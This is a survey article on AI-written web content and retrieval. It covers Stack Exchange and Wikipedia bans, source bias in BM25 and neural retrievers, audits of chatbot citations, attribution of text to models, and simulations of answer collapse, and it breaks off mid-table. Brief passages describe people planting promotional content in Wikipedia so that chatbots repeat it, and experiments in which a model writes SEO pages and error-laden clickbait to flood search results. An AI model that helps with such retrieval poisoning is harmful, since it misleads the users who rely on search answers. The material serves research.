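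AI could have caused the 14% rise in these words by writing far fewer than 14% of the answers. Before 2023, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words, and a 14% rise would bring that to about 6.4%. If, hypothetically, half of all AI-written answers contained a listed word, AI would need to have written just under 2% of answers to cause the rise. If only a fifth did, it would need to have written about 5%.

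The rise varied by site. The words became about 29% more common, relative to the ordinary ones, on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and no more common on the most edited third. Liu found the same pattern among answers that nobody had edited, which suggests that it did not come from editors removing AI text. The pattern also depended on how often authors revised their own answers, and edits by other people explained little more. Sites whose authors take care over their answers may attract fewer people who paste in a chatbot's. Liu could not observe who used a model and had no record of which sites had a ban, so the data cannot show whether bans worked.

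None of these studies followed individual writers, so it is unknown whether people publish the same text elsewhere after one site rejects it. A user whose answer Stack Overflow deletes can post it within minutes on a personal blog, where Google and Bing may index it.

### The case for bans and for permissive rules

Ma and colleagues estimated the effects of bans by comparing changes on Stack Exchange sites that banned AI text with changes on similar sites that did not. After a ban, questions rose by 13% on average while answers per question stayed the same, which implies that volunteers wrote more answers in total. But the share of questions that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so they may not apply to Stack Overflow.

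The results give some support to each side. Questions increased on subjects where models were less reliable and people valued contact with other people, which suggests that a promise of human answers attracts users. But timely answers became rarer on subjects that models handle well, where a ban removes useful help. Permissive rules also avoid false accusations against writers and allow accurate AI text that might otherwise never exist. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organisation initially did not consider AI use a problem if the content was accurate, but it became stricter after finding that the text often could not be verified against its sources.

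Better models weaken the argument from accuracy, but Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the problem remains "very, very bad" even though newer models invent less, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. The argument from workload depends less on how good the models are. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* was worried that people could generate bogus content faster than volunteers could delete it. Even if only one AI-written article in twenty contained a serious error, volunteers would have to check all twenty to find it.

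Ross adds that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so people who want to promote a product or a cause now target even obscure articles. AI lets them easily imitate the encyclopedia's neutral tone. Few people may open such an article, but a chatbot can repeat its contents to anyone who asks about the subject.

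## How search systems rank AI-written pages

A page in the index normally reaches an instance only if it ranks near the top for the instance's query. Large search systems usually rank pages in two stages. A fast method first picks candidates from the whole index by comparing each page with the query, using either their words or numerical representations of their meaning. A slower program called a re-ranker, which may be a language model, then orders the candidates. AI-written text can gain an advantage in either stage. Most experiments compare AI-written text in general with human text, and few test whether a model favours its own text.

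### Matching words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that many systems still use, scores a page by the query words it contains. Each query word adds its rarity multiplied by a credit for how often the page uses it:

rarity = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

credit = (k + 1) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f)

N is the number of pages in the index, n is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs on this page, and L is the page's length relative to the average. The system's operator chooses the constants k and b. If 1,000 pages in an index of a million contain "pesto" and 300,000 contain "long", the rarity of "pesto" is 6.9 and that of "long" is 0.8. If k is 1.2, a page of average length gets a credit of 1.0 for one occurrence of a word, about 2.0 for ten, and never more than 2.2. Rare words therefore count more than common ones, and repeating a word soon adds little.

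BM25 does not account for meaning. If the café owner searches for "how long does opened pesto keep", an article on the "shelf life" of "unsealed pesto" matches only the word "pesto".

In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether term-based ranking formulas such as BM25 favour human or AI text. They had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human-written documents without changing the meaning, then searched the originals and rewrites together. They measured preference on a scale from −1 (for AI text) to 1 (for human text). With human-written queries, BM25 favoured human text in all eight collections, by 0.18 on average. When GPT-4 rewrote the queries, the average fell to 0.03, and BM25 slightly favoured AI text in three collections.

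The difference comes from vocabulary. Llama 3 used a wider range of synonyms than people did and often chose more formal words, such as "significant" for "important". BM25 favoured whichever documents had word frequencies closer to those of the queries, and its preference correlated strongly with this closeness (0.95). With human queries, BM25 also ranked human answers above those ChatGPT had written from scratch.

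Agents write their own queries, which largely removes the advantage that human pages get from a person's wording. One model rewrote the documents and another rewrote the queries, so the result concerns AI-written text in general. A model's queries might match its own pages even more closely, but Huang, Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing meanings

A dense retriever is a neural network that turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search system computes the embeddings of all its pages in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's embedding, multiplies each number in it by the corresponding number in a page's embedding, and adds up the products to get that page's relevance score. An article on unsealed pesto can therefore score well for a query about opened pesto.

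Developers usually start with a pretrained language model such as BERT and train it further on labeled examples. Each example contains a query, a passage that people marked as relevant, and other passages used as wrong answers. Training adjusts the model to score the relevant passage higher than the others. The most common source of examples is MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages.

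In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that neural retrievers tend to rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, which they called source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, and had ChatGPT rewrite the abstracts too. Because a rewrite keeps the meaning, it should be relevant to the same queries as the original. The researchers mixed the originals with the rewrites and checked which ranked higher. Neural re-rankers favoured the rewrites even more strongly than neural retrievers did.

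*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the result with four retrievers, all of which tended to rank AI rewrites above the human originals on both collections. ANCE, for example, put the right human abstract first for 15.3% of the scientific queries and its AI rewrite first for 24.7%.

### The dispute over the cause

Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text has a more focused meaning with less noise, and that retrievers handle it more easily because it has low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. AI text usually has low perplexity because models mostly pick probable tokens. Others suggested that a retriever might score text from a related model highly because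 retrievers and chatbots are similar kinds of network with similar pretraining.

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that perplexity affects relevance scores. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours probable tokens. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which has lower perplexity, and this text got higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in each of three datasets. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that changing a text's embedding so that the language model predicts the text better also raises its relevance score.

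Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression to separate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a person or a model wrote it. The second stage uses that prediction to explain the relevance score. Lower perplexity went with significantly higher scores in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the method assumes that AI authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If AI text also scores higher for another reason, such as clearer structure, the estimated effect of perplexity wrongly includes that advantage.

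Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers before they were trained on relevance examples and found no consistent preference for human or AI text, which suggests that architecture and pretraining alone are not enough to cause source bias. One of the four, Contriever, ranked the human abstract first for 27.7% of the scientific queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. The public version of Contriever with additional MS MARCO training has the same architecture but showed the opposite preference, ranking the human abstract first for 24.0% of the queries and the AI version first for 31.0%.

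The evidence from the other three retrievers is less clear. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured AI text at the top rank, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before the training. In most cases, Xion and Nejdl's own training runs also made these retrievers much worse at finding the right passage, so they do not represent the retrievers a search company would use well.

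*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and compared the human and AI shares of the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance examples favoured AI text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. Three retrievers without such training favoured it in only 16 of 42 combinations, but this rose to 38 after the researchers trained them on MS MARCO. Some large preferences for AI text shrank after this training, so it seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for AI text, whether they start above or below that level.

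Huang, Bi and colleagues argue that retrievers learn to favor AI text from their training examples. In the MS MARCO dataset, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher will also score AI text higher.

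The researchers tested the idea by training BERT with different wrong answers. When the wrong answers were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, and so were about as polished as the right ones, the average preference for AI text was only 0.02 on a scale up to 1. When they were similar-looking passages from the wider collection, it was 0.11. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished retrievers, because the researchers changed only the wrong answers. However, the low-bias version was also less accurate, and changing the wrong answers affects the difficulty of the task as well as the polish of the text.

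Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) show in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* how easily a retriever can learn such a bias. They added the meaningless mark "[X]" to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the others. After training, relevant documents without the mark became harder to find, while BM25, which is not trained on examples, was unaffected. They also found that retrievers trained on ordinary data come to favour comprehensive, self-contained explanations over fragments and practical step-by-step guides. They did not test AI text, but chatbots often write in that explanatory style.

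Low perplexity may therefore be one of the features retrievers learn to reward, but it explains little by itself. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang, Bi and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance score. A slight effect could still decide the order of two passages that say the same thing, but when Xion and Nejdl compared such pairs, using the retriever's own network to measure perplexity, the more predictable passage often scored higher in less than half of them. For Contriever on scientific abstracts, the figure was 42.2%. Their measure is imperfect because they attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to a network that later training had changed.

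Training is the best-supported explanation for source bias so far, although Huang, Bi and colleagues call it a plausible contributor and not the sole cause. If training contributes, source bias can change as training data changes. All four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers came to favour human text after training on human-written Wikipedia passages. When Contriever was trained on AI rewrites of the same passages, it favoured AI text. If search companies train new retrievers on web pages that are increasingly AI-written, bias toward AI text could grow without anyone intending it.

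These experiments used openly available retrievers. Google and Bing also use signals such as links, and try to demote spam. Source bias could therefore raise an AI-written page's score in one part of a commercial system, but the page could still rank low because it lacks links.

### Asking a language model to rank

A language model can also act as the re-ranker. The software puts the query and the candidate pages into the model's context and prompts the model to rank the pages. The model can then be ranking text it wrote itself, so a preference for its own text could affect the results in addition to source bias.

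*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues to separate models' preference for their own text from their preference for model-written text in general. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five then chose between each of these descriptions and a human-written one. Choosing between two descriptions is simpler than ranking search results, but the experiment includes every combination of writer and chooser. The own-model premium is the average rate at which models chose their own text minus the average rate at which they chose other models' text.

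The premium for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there was no clear preference. The experiment would have detected a five-point premium 97% of the time. All five models did strongly prefer AI text in general, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The order of the options also had a large effect. Models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. The experiment showed each pair in both orders, so this effect doesn't favour either text overall. But in a single ranking, a page's place in the prompt could matter more than who wrote it.

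Żatuchin found a premium of 14.8 points in a different experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using a retrieved text and a model-written text. A model's own text there also contained the model's own answer, so the premium may reflect agreement with the content instead of a preference for the style. A model's style and its answers usually appear together in the retrieval loop too. When the café owner's chatbot finds the blogger's article, it finds both its own prose and its own figure of three weeks.

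### Filling the top ten with synthetic pages

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) examined what happens as AI-written pages accumulate. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 synthetic pages per question, based on random selections of the ten original pages. They instructed the model to act as a specialist in search-engine optimisation and include rare keywords from the originals.

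In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added one synthetic page per question and kept the original ten. The synthetic share rose to 50% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano used them to write an answer with citations. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with MS MARCO's reference answers.

| Synthetic share of all pages | BM25: share of top ten | BM25: share of citations | BM25: correct answers | Model ranker: share of top ten | Model ranker: share of citations | Model ranker: correct answers |
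|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

The 43% and 45% in the second row are close to the maximum of 50%, because only five synthetic pages existed per question at that point. Both rankers placed more than four of the five in the top ten on average. By the last round, about eight of the top ten were synthetic, although all ten original pages were still available. The model ranker's lead over BM25 at 50% had disappeared by then. Synthetic pages also made up a somewhat larger share of GPT-5-nano's citations than of the top ten.

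Answer accuracy hardly changed, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that most sources were now synthetic. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, though they did not measure how much the pages differed from one another. GPT-5-nano had made every synthetic page from the same ten originals, so eight synthetic results that agree may all repeat a single original.

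The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from source bias. The synthetic pages were correct more often than the originals (66.8% against 51.7%), and GPT-5-nano had written them for the specific question with useful keywords. The keywords probably explain why BM25 ranked these pages higher, even though it ranks human text higher when the two versions have the same meaning. A fair comparison would need human writers given the same sources and instructions.

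In a second, adversarial condition, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait pages without seeing the originals and then replaced facts with plausible errors. BM25 gave these pages 14% of the top ten when they made up a third of all pages, 24% when they made up half, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The model ranker gave them less than 0.1% in every case. Even when BM25 ranked them in the top ten, GPT-5-nano cited them at most 0.5% of the time. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, though chance may explain part of this small drop.

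This result offers only limited reassurance about the retrieval loop. GPT-5-nano had inserted these errors on instruction, so it may have rejected many of the pages because they contradicted the answer it would have given. An unintended error, such as the three weeks for pesto, would match the model's own answer, so the same filter might let it through.

GPT-5-nano wrote the pages, ranked them and answered from them, so the test was partly about how a model treats its own pages. To show whether that mattered, another company's model could have written its own synthetic pages from the same originals, and both models could have ranked both sets. If each model had ranked its own pages higher, that would be evidence of self-preference. If both had ranked the two sets about equally high, the advantage would come from the pages' content or from a shared preference for AI text. Żatuchin's results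 make it unlikely that style alone has a large effect, and BM25, which cannot detect who wrote a page, had almost the same share of synthetic pages as GPT-5-nano.

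## How often AI systems cite AI-written pages, and pages by their own model

Outsiders can see the pages a chatbot cites but not every page it reads, so several teams have put questions to live systems and run AI detectors on the cited sources. The AI-written share in these audits ranges from about 7% to 43%, and both the lowest and highest figures are for ChatGPT. The audits all cover AI-written text in general, and nobody has measured how often a system cites pages written by its own model, so that rate can only be roughly estimated.

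### An audit of four chatbots

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. Real users had typed these questions into search chatbots. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classed 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

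The paper also gives shares of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. It describes these as shares of all the pages a system cited, including those the researchers could not read, so they are not directly comparable with the 16%. ChatGPT's 7.3%, for example, is 765 of 10,453 cited pages. If 27% of its pages were unreadable, as in the whole sample, the share among readable pages would be about 10%. The percentages for the other three systems do not quite match the paper's counts, which give 26.9% for Copilot, 15.1% for Gemini and 8.4% for Perplexity, but the order of the systems is the same.

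The 16% is probably too low. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same fraction of the AI-written pages among the cited sources, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is uncertain because some of the 105 articles may have been written by people, and all came from news and lifestyle sites, not pages about health or climate. The researchers treat their result as a lower bound.

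Most of the AI-written sources came from sites that the chatbots seldom cited. Pangram flagged at least one page on 1,754 domains, and exactly one page on two-thirds of these. A few sites seem to be AI-written throughout, including iere.org (all 62 cited pages) and biologyinsights.com (all 41). A search company could easily block those sites, but a blocklist would not help much with the more than a thousand domains with only one flagged page. Pangram also flagged 61 of 520 Reddit pages and 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages. Readers would have had trouble noticing, since the researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no disclosure of AI use.

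### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* describes Originality.ai's study of 29,000 queries about health, finance, law and politics. The company classed 10.4% of the cited pages as AI-generated and 74.4% as human-written, and could not classify the other 15.2%. Leaving out the unclassified pages raises the AI share to 12.3%. Originality.ai sells the detector it used and advertises it on the same page as the study, so it profits when readers worry about AI-written sources. Its figure is nonetheless lower than the 16% from Allaham and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University.

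About half of the pages cited in the Overviews did not appear among Google's top 100 results for the query. AI-written pages made up 12.8% of these and 7.7% of those in the top 100.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* that the Overviews cited AI-written pages at a higher rate than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. This means that an AI-written page was more likely to be cited, not that most citations went to AI-written pages. The difference came mainly from citations to pages outside the retrieved results, so Google's visible ranking cannot fully explain it, and how the Overviews find additional sources may matter more. Because the study was observational, it also cannot rule out that the AI-written pages answered the questions more directly.

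The two studies are not independent. Both took queries on the same kinds of subject from the same dataset, and Jonathan Gillham, one of Kakimov's co-authors, founded Originality.ai. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* (Ong, 2025) reported a similar preference a year earlier, but Ong works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, and the study used Ahrefs's own detector.

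Other evidence suggests that the Overviews choose fairly reputable sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and got 7,583 Overviews. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, pages cited in the Overviews averaged 0.732, while first-page results for the same searches averaged 0.611. An earlier study, which sorted sites into broad credibility classes, found the Overviews' sources less credible than ordinary results. In the 2026 study, 29.8% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of results, which fits other evidence that the Overviews draw on their own pool of sources.

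This does not contradict the audits of AI text, because a domain's reputation is weak evidence of who wrote a particular page. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 35 of the 78 cited pages from the *Times of India* were AI-generated. The ratings also cover only 11,520 domains, so Xu and colleagues could score just 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page results. Pages from small AI-written sites probably went mostly unscored. In addition, more than half of the trending queries were about sport, where established news outlets supply many of the pages.

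### Why ChatGPT's share is 7% in one audit and 43% in another

Druck and Smith ran the detector GPTZero on the pages that ChatGPT cited in answering their questions. It classed 38.9% as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The January figure matches the citation rate for self-authored articles in their experiments only by coincidence. Several differences between the audits help explain why these figures are so far above 7.3%.

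The kind of question probably matters most. Most of Druck and Smith's questions compare products, brands or places, and companies have a strong incentive to mass-produce pages that might appear in the answers. In June the AI share was 45.8% for these questions and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Allaham and Diakopoulos used questions such as whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. Government sites and medical journals cover that subject extensively, and they publish less AI text.

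Unreadable pages account for a smaller part of the gap. Druck and Smith could only classify pages whose text they had, and leaving unreadable pages out of ChatGPT's figure raises it from 7.3% to roughly 10%, as calculated above.

The two teams also treated mixed text differently. Druck and Smith counted a page as AI-written if GPTZero labelled it "mixed", whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos left out 283 pages that Pangram rated "possibly AI". Adding all 283 would raise their overall share of AI-written pages only from 16.0% to 17.4%. GPTZero's mixed category could be much larger on commercial pages, but Druck and Smith do not report it separately.

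The choice of detector may matter less. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran both Pangram and GPTZero on the 105 articles from AI-written news sites. Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73, although the two gave different results for 19 of the articles. Their results could still differ more on product comparisons.

After these adjustments, a gap remains between about 10% for politics, health and the environment and 27.5% for Druck and Smith's general questions. These came from search keywords, which marketers also target, so the difference in subject matter may explain much of the remaining gap. Running both detectors on both collections of pages would show how much.

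Druck and Smith work for Graphite, an agency whose clients want to appear in chatbots' answers. That interest shaped their choice of questions, some of which came from Graphite's own tool for tracking prompts. Graphite also gets attention from striking findings about AI search. Druck and Smith have published their raw data, so others can check the results. For now it seems best to use their figure for questions about what to buy, and Allaham and Diakopoulos's much lower figure for questions about public affairs and health.

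### Identifying the model behind a text

To find the same-model share, an auditor would also need to know which model wrote each AI-written page. Models differ in wording and punctuation, and software can learn these differences. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) made five versions of an open language model, each trained further on texts from one model family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama). Their system, ATLAS, uses each version to calculate the probability of every token in an unidentified text. A family scores 1 on a token if its version gave that token the highest probability, and less otherwise. ATLAS picks the family with the highest average score over the whole text. Capping the score at 1 prevents a few unusual tokens from deciding the result.

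ATLAS identified the correct model family for 99.7% of texts when its training data covered both the subject area and the model versions. Accuracy was 98.0% on new subject areas, 84.3% on newer model versions, and 74.3% when both were new, compared with 20% for guessing. The test with both new is closest to an audit of the live web, where new model versions appear every few months. However, the test did not include text from other model families, which the web also contains.

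A general-purpose model can identify which company's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other models to name the author of each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for no more than about 35% of those from the other eight companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for 59% of the texts from the three large companies and almost none of the rest. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

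Even the best of these results is not good enough for an audit, which must identify pages written by the same weights. The models rarely recognised the exact version that wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It could tell a page by Claude from a page by GPT, but hardly ever a page by the current Claude from one by its predecessor.

Some models from different companies also write alike. The three best models in the test attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Ko and colleagues found that earlier versions of both also resembled Claude, while most texts by DeepSeek's V4-Pro resembled GPT's. A possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ATLAS correctly identified the original family of all six models publicly known to be distilled, so style can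 evidently carry over, but resemblance alone does not prove distillation.

Such confusion inflates an audit's count. Suppose Claude wrote 100 of the pages in a sample and Kimi K3 wrote 50. A detector that recognised all of Claude's pages but also attributed 90% of Kimi's to Claude would report 145 pages by Claude, of which 45, nearly a third, would be Kimi's. The high accuracy on Anthropic's own texts would not reveal this error.

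The source of company blog posts, which are more like the pages retrieved for Druck and Smith's questions, may be harder still to identify. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) had five models write blog posts from the same briefs as real company posts, then identified the source from structural features such as whether the post states its thesis before the first section. The method chose between six sources (the five models and a human) and was right for 68.6% of posts. It recognised the human posts almost perfectly, so its accuracy among the five models must have been about 63%. Claude's posts were the hardest to identify.

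### An estimate of the same-model share

Without a measurement, simple arithmetic can at least show which quantities matter. Let *a* be the AI-written share of cited pages, *m* the fraction of those pages that the citing model wrote, and *n* the number of sources in an answer. If each source is an independent draw, then

same-model share = *a* × *m*

chance that an answer cites at least one same-model page = 1 − (1 − *a* × *m*)ⁿ

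If 16% of sources are AI-written, the figure from Allaham and Diakopoulos, and one model wrote 40% of those, then that model wrote 6.4% of all sources. The 40% is a guess for illustration, since no audit has measured it. At that rate, an answer with ten sources has a 48% chance (1 − 0.936¹⁰) of citing at least one page by that model.

Ten sources is a reasonable round number. The four chatbots cited between 7.3 and 14.7 sources per question on average, with ChatGPT at the top. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions, found an average of 8.5 among Overviews that cited anything. The other inputs have a larger effect:

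| AI-written share (*a*) | Model's part of it (*m*) | Same-model share | Sources (*n*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40% | 6.4% | 10 | 48% |
| 16% | 40% | 6.4% | 8 | 41% |
| 16% | 10% | 1.6% | 10 | 15% |
| 7.3% | 40% | 2.9% | 15 | 36% |
| 42.7% | 40% | 17.1% | 15 | 94% |

The last two rows use the two conflicting figures for ChatGPT and about the number of sources it cited per question. The row where *m* is 10% may be the most realistic for a single model. Even if one company's models wrote 40% of the AI-written pages, many of those pages would come from versions it has since replaced. If a quarter of the company's pages came from the current version, *m* would be 10%.

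Sources are not really independent either. AI-written pages are common for some questions and rare for others, which lowers the chance that an answer contains at least one. If all of them fell on half of the questions, the same-model share would be 12.8% for those questions and zero for the rest. Across all answers, the chance of containing at least one same-model page would drop from 48% to 37%.

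Few of the same-model pages in this estimate would be self-authored references, the kind that had a strong influence in Druck and Smith's experiments. If the café owner asks how long opened pesto keeps, the sources might well include a same-model page about basil, but they would include the blogger's article much less often.

### Why these audits reveal little about agents

The audits recorded the sources chatbots cited in single answers to people's questions. An agent fixing a program or planning a purchase writes its own queries, often many in a row, and revises them based on what it finds. It may open a code repository, a manufacturer's manual and a forum thread about an error message without citing any of them in its final report. Allaham and Diakopoulos studied only information-seeking questions, one at a time, and counted only cited sources. Druck and Smith leave searches by agents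 to future work.

An agent's search tool may also return different pages than a chatbot would find. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 11,500 queries that compared the sources retrieved by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, two of these systems shared less than a fifth of their combined sources (a Jaccard similarity below 0.2). If one company's systems differ this much, figures from a chatbot are a weak guide to an agent that uses another search service.

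The chance of reading a same-model page also depends on how many pages an agent reads. With a same-model share of 6.4%, an agent that read 100 independently chosen pages would almost certainly read at least one by its own model, so that chance would no longer be informative. It would be more useful to know whether the agent relied on the page for a step that mattered, but citations are little evidence of this.

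### How to measure the same-model share

An AI developer could measure the share far better than outsiders, because it has records of what its models read and wrote. It could draw random samples of chatbot and agent sessions separately from its logs and list every page that entered a context. Zhang, He and Yao (2026) distinguish between selecting a page as a source and absorbing it, which means using its wording, evidence or facts in the answer. Researchers could use the logs to study both, as well as pages that an instance read but did not cite.

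The developer could recognise its own models' text by keeping fingerprints of their outputs. Software would divide each output into overlapping sequences of, say, twelve words and convert each sequence into a short code. It would do the same with each retrieved page and look for long runs of matching codes. If the blogger had posted the chatbot's pesto article unchanged, nearly all of its codes would match a stored output, and the record would show exactly which version of the model wrote it. A page by Kimi K3 would produce no such match, even if its style closely resembled Claude's.

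Thorough rewording would defeat this method. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, could help with lightly edited text. According to Madler, Anthropic introduced one in August 2026 and acknowledges that it does not survive a complete rewording. The study would therefore miss some pages even with a watermark.

A match also does not show whether the page took the passage from the model, since the model may have quoted a page that was already online. Dated page histories from the Internet Archive, Common Crawl or Wikipedia's revision records can often resolve this. If the archived page contained the passage before the model produced it, the page cannot have taken it from that output. If the passage appeared only afterwards and no older copy exists elsewhere, the model is a likely source. Gaps between archive visits would leave some cases undecided.

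Researchers can use the same histories to check for false matches, because the method must be wrong whenever it attributes text to a model released after the text was archived. To estimate how many pages the method misses, they could have volunteers edit a few hundred model-written articles to different degrees and count how many it still recognises.

If the true share were 1%, a random sample of about 9,500 pages would estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Pages from one session tend to be related, so the developer would do better to take a few pages from each of many sessions. It should report pages by the current version, pages by earlier versions and self-authored references separately, because their effects may differ. Agreements with business customers may prevent it from storing some outputs, which would make the result a lower bound. A developer has a commercial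 reason to prefer a low number, so an outside auditor should choose the sample and run the matching.

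## What happens to answers when a model retrieves its own articles

The evidence on how a model's own pages affect its answers comes from simulations. In the largest set, Druck and Smith had models repeatedly answer questions from articles based on their own earlier answers. By the end, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) had reached answer collapse, in which repeated answers to a question all have the same meaning. Every article added in a simulation was written by the model being tested, so the result does not apply directly to AI-written text in general.

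### One round and three designs

A simulation begins with a question and the pages that a commercial system cited in reply to it in January 2026. The pages came from ChatGPT for the OpenAI models and from Google's AI Overviews for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software puts the text of the references into the context in random order, without their web addresses.
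2. The model answers the question ten times from these references, citing them by number. Each answer comes from a separate instance that cannot see the other nine.
3. The software strips the citation numbers from an answer and tells the model to expand it into an online article without changing what it says.
4. The new article becomes available as a reference for the next round.

The three designs differ in how many articles the model writes and what happens to the original pages. In the replace-all design, the model expands all ten answers into articles that replace every reference, and it repeats this for ten rounds. In the replace-one design, one article replaces one original page each round, so no originals remain by round ten of twenty.

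The search design runs for 30 rounds. Each round adds one article to a pool that contains the original pages, and removes nothing. A search tool picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool for the context. This design is the most realistic of the three because the model can read a new article only if the search tool picks passages from it over others from the original pages.

### Measuring collapse

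Druck and Smith tested for collapse differently in their two kinds of question. Answers to a comparison question, such as which restaurants are best, count as collapsed only when all ten name exactly the same things, so one extra restaurant in one answer is enough to fail the test. For more general questions, GPT-5.2 checks ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the answers count as collapsed if it judges every pair to be paraphrases. This test is a little more lenient, because if one answer differed from the other nine, there is about an 8% chance that none of the ten sampled pairs would include it.

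The question about the best Twitch streamers shows how collapse develops. At first, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. By the fifth round of the replace-one design, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, who had been in many of the first answers, was in none. The researchers ran this question nine times and different streamers remained each time, so the final list depended partly on chance.

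Across the simulations, about 7% to 10% of the things named in every initial answer were missing at the end. For example, all ten initial answers to a question about the best video games included *Half-Life*, but none did after ten rounds of the replace-all design.

Collapse measures how similar answers are, not whether they are correct. The final list of streamers may be as good as any of the first ten. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because everyone should get the same answer to those. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) gives the similar example of a shop's closing time, for which nobody wants varied answers. If all ten answers to the pesto question were the same, they would count as collapsed whether the answer was five days or three weeks.

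### How often answers collapsed

The table shows the percentage of questions with collapsed answers in the first round, before any self-authored article was available, and in the last round. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Design | Model | Comparison questions, start → end | General questions, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% (101) | 29.8% → 91.2% (57) |
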